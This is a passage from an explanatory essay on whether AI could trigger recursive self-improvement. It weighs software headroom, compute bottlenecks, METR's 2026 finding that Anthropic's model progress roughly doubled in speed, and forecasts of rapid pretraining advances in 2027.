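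The estimates of r describe the past, when methods were further from any limit. As the software approaches the best that a chip can run, r has to fall towards zero, because at the limit no amount of research can double the efficiency again. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls in a straight line until the headroom runs out. It drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With 13 orders of magnitude of headroom, that is after seven doublings, or a gain of more than 100-fold. With three orders of magnitude, it is after fewer than two doublings, or about threefold. Progress continues after that, but each step takes longer than the last unless enough chips or people are added to compensate. If r starts at 2, it drops below 1 halfway, after about 21 doublings with 13 orders of magnitude of headroom and 5 with three.

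In Davidson's simulation, too, only the most extreme jumps depend on a very large gap. When he raised the maximum headroom he allowed beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of fitting three years of progress into less than one year hardly changed. The chance of fitting ten years into one rose from roughly 15 percent to about 25 percent, and the chance of fitting fifteen years into four months rose from about zero to about 10 percent.

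### Waiting for experiments

The compute-bottleneck objection to the loop is that even a million AI researchers would need chips to test new training methods. If research needs both thinking and experiments, extra thinking may stop helping long before the gap closes.

Economists model it with a formula for research output R that combines experiment compute K and labour L:

R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

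ρ measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is above zero, unlimited labour gives unlimited output even with fixed compute. If it is below zero, output can't exceed a fixed multiple of its starting value, no matter how many researchers there are. With compute fixed and both inputs starting at 1, infinite labour could speed up research at most 2-fold when ρ is −1, 4-fold when it is −0.5 and 32-fold when it is −0.2. Whether the loop dies out therefore depends on small differences in ρ, which is very hard to measure.

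Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite results. In the simpler one, labour can replace compute quite easily. In the other, which accounts for experiments near the frontier getting larger as the models do, the two are complements and compute is a bottleneck. The data are patchy and cover only four companies over ten years, so they can't settle which model is right.

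People who expect a fast loop reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can test ten times as many ideas at a given level of capability. Better researchers also choose better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from each result. But developers use efficiency gains to build larger models, so the most important tests tend to need about as much compute as before.

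If the chips at the New Carlisle data centre average a third of their top speed, it could do a test run of 10^22 FLOP about 2,000 times a day, or one of 10^24 about 20 times a day. A full-scale run of 10^26 FLOP would take five days. That allows many experiments on improvements that work at every size. But even a brilliant researcher could make only about 70 attempts a year at improvements whose benefit appears only in very large runs, and fewer in practice, because the company needs most of the chips for other things. The transformer was one of these scale-dependent improvements, so limited computing power may most slow the discoveries that would matter most.

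Two METR researchers and seven other economists present several simple models of the whole loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists several ways an acceleration could stall. Data, training compute, experiments or the compute for running AI researchers could run short, or AI could get better at particular parts of research without improving in general. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how a model's capability affects the speed of algorithmic progress, and they call their own numbers a very loose first draft. They also note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from ordinary feedback to fully autonomous growth, which explains some of the public argument over whether it has begun.

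### Anthropic at twice the speed

The best evidence about the loop in practice comes from Anthropic, where a METR team had access for eleven weeks in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

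Most of the reasoning behind these conclusions isn't public. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders can test only the benchmark scores.

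The scores can be interpreted in other ways. METR's own estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analytical choices, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes all developers' models. METR also acknowledges that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Toby Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that progress is about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the public part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes both arguments. It also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding against public data, expecting to undermine it, and was convinced.

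*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a stronger reason to doubt that AI help with research explains Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount a year later, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's faster pace has lasted too, which weakens the usual objection that a one-off cause can't explain a lasting speedup. Anthropic probably redacted the information that would distinguish the two explanations.

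If METR is right, research labour must have sped up far more than model progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates by how much. Better methods are only one source of progress besides compute, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten.

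In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model put their own speed-up at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. Estimates also differ on how much faster staff must work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour is enough, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eightfold. Anthropic had estimated about 40-fold, ten times the roughly fourfold uplift it was then seeing. With estimates this far apart, predictions of the next doubling can't be very exact.

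Doubling the pace turns two years of progress into one, which is not a jump unless the speed-up compounds. 80,000 Hours describes a sequence in which two years of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. That is eight years of progress in less than two years, and if the sequence never ended, it would fit any amount of progress into two years. Running out of headroom is one thing that would end it. At the recent 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, three orders of magnitude of headroom equal about two and a half years of progress, so a loop that relied on software alone would run out during the second step. Thirteen orders of magnitude equal about eleven years, enough for all four steps.

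According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident. From its interviews, AI still seems to speed up research mostly as an assistant. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, says he was seriously wrong and now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. He had argued against a sudden jump from a new learning method, and he has changed his mind about how fast many small improvements to the existing method can come.

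### An avalanche in 2027

In the post in which OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Jakub Pachocki wrote that a sudden transformation like the one in mathematics is plausible in deep learning, and that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He argues that simple insights in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years, and that an AI that could find them might find many at once.

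History gives this some support. The Chinchilla correction, for instance, took no new mathematics or hardware. If developers are making many other mistakes like the one it fixed, an AI could find a lot of them in a few weeks. Pachocki reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, although he doesn't think automation was the main cause of the company's sharp gains in 2026.

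The comparison with mathematics is weaker where experiments matter, and Pachocki notes that deep learning relies on them more. A computer can check a finished proof with little compute, and the proof holds at every scale. A training method that works at 10^22 FLOP may fail at 10^26, and the developer can find out only by running it at that scale. Mathematics also offers thousands of separate problems, so a model that fails at most of them can still solve many, whereas a new pretraining method has to work with the rest of the training program. In the MIT team's reruns, the improvements together gave much less than you would expect from their separate gains. An AI could therefore find many real improvements to pretraining in 2027, and its developer could still gain much less than the number of discoveries suggests.
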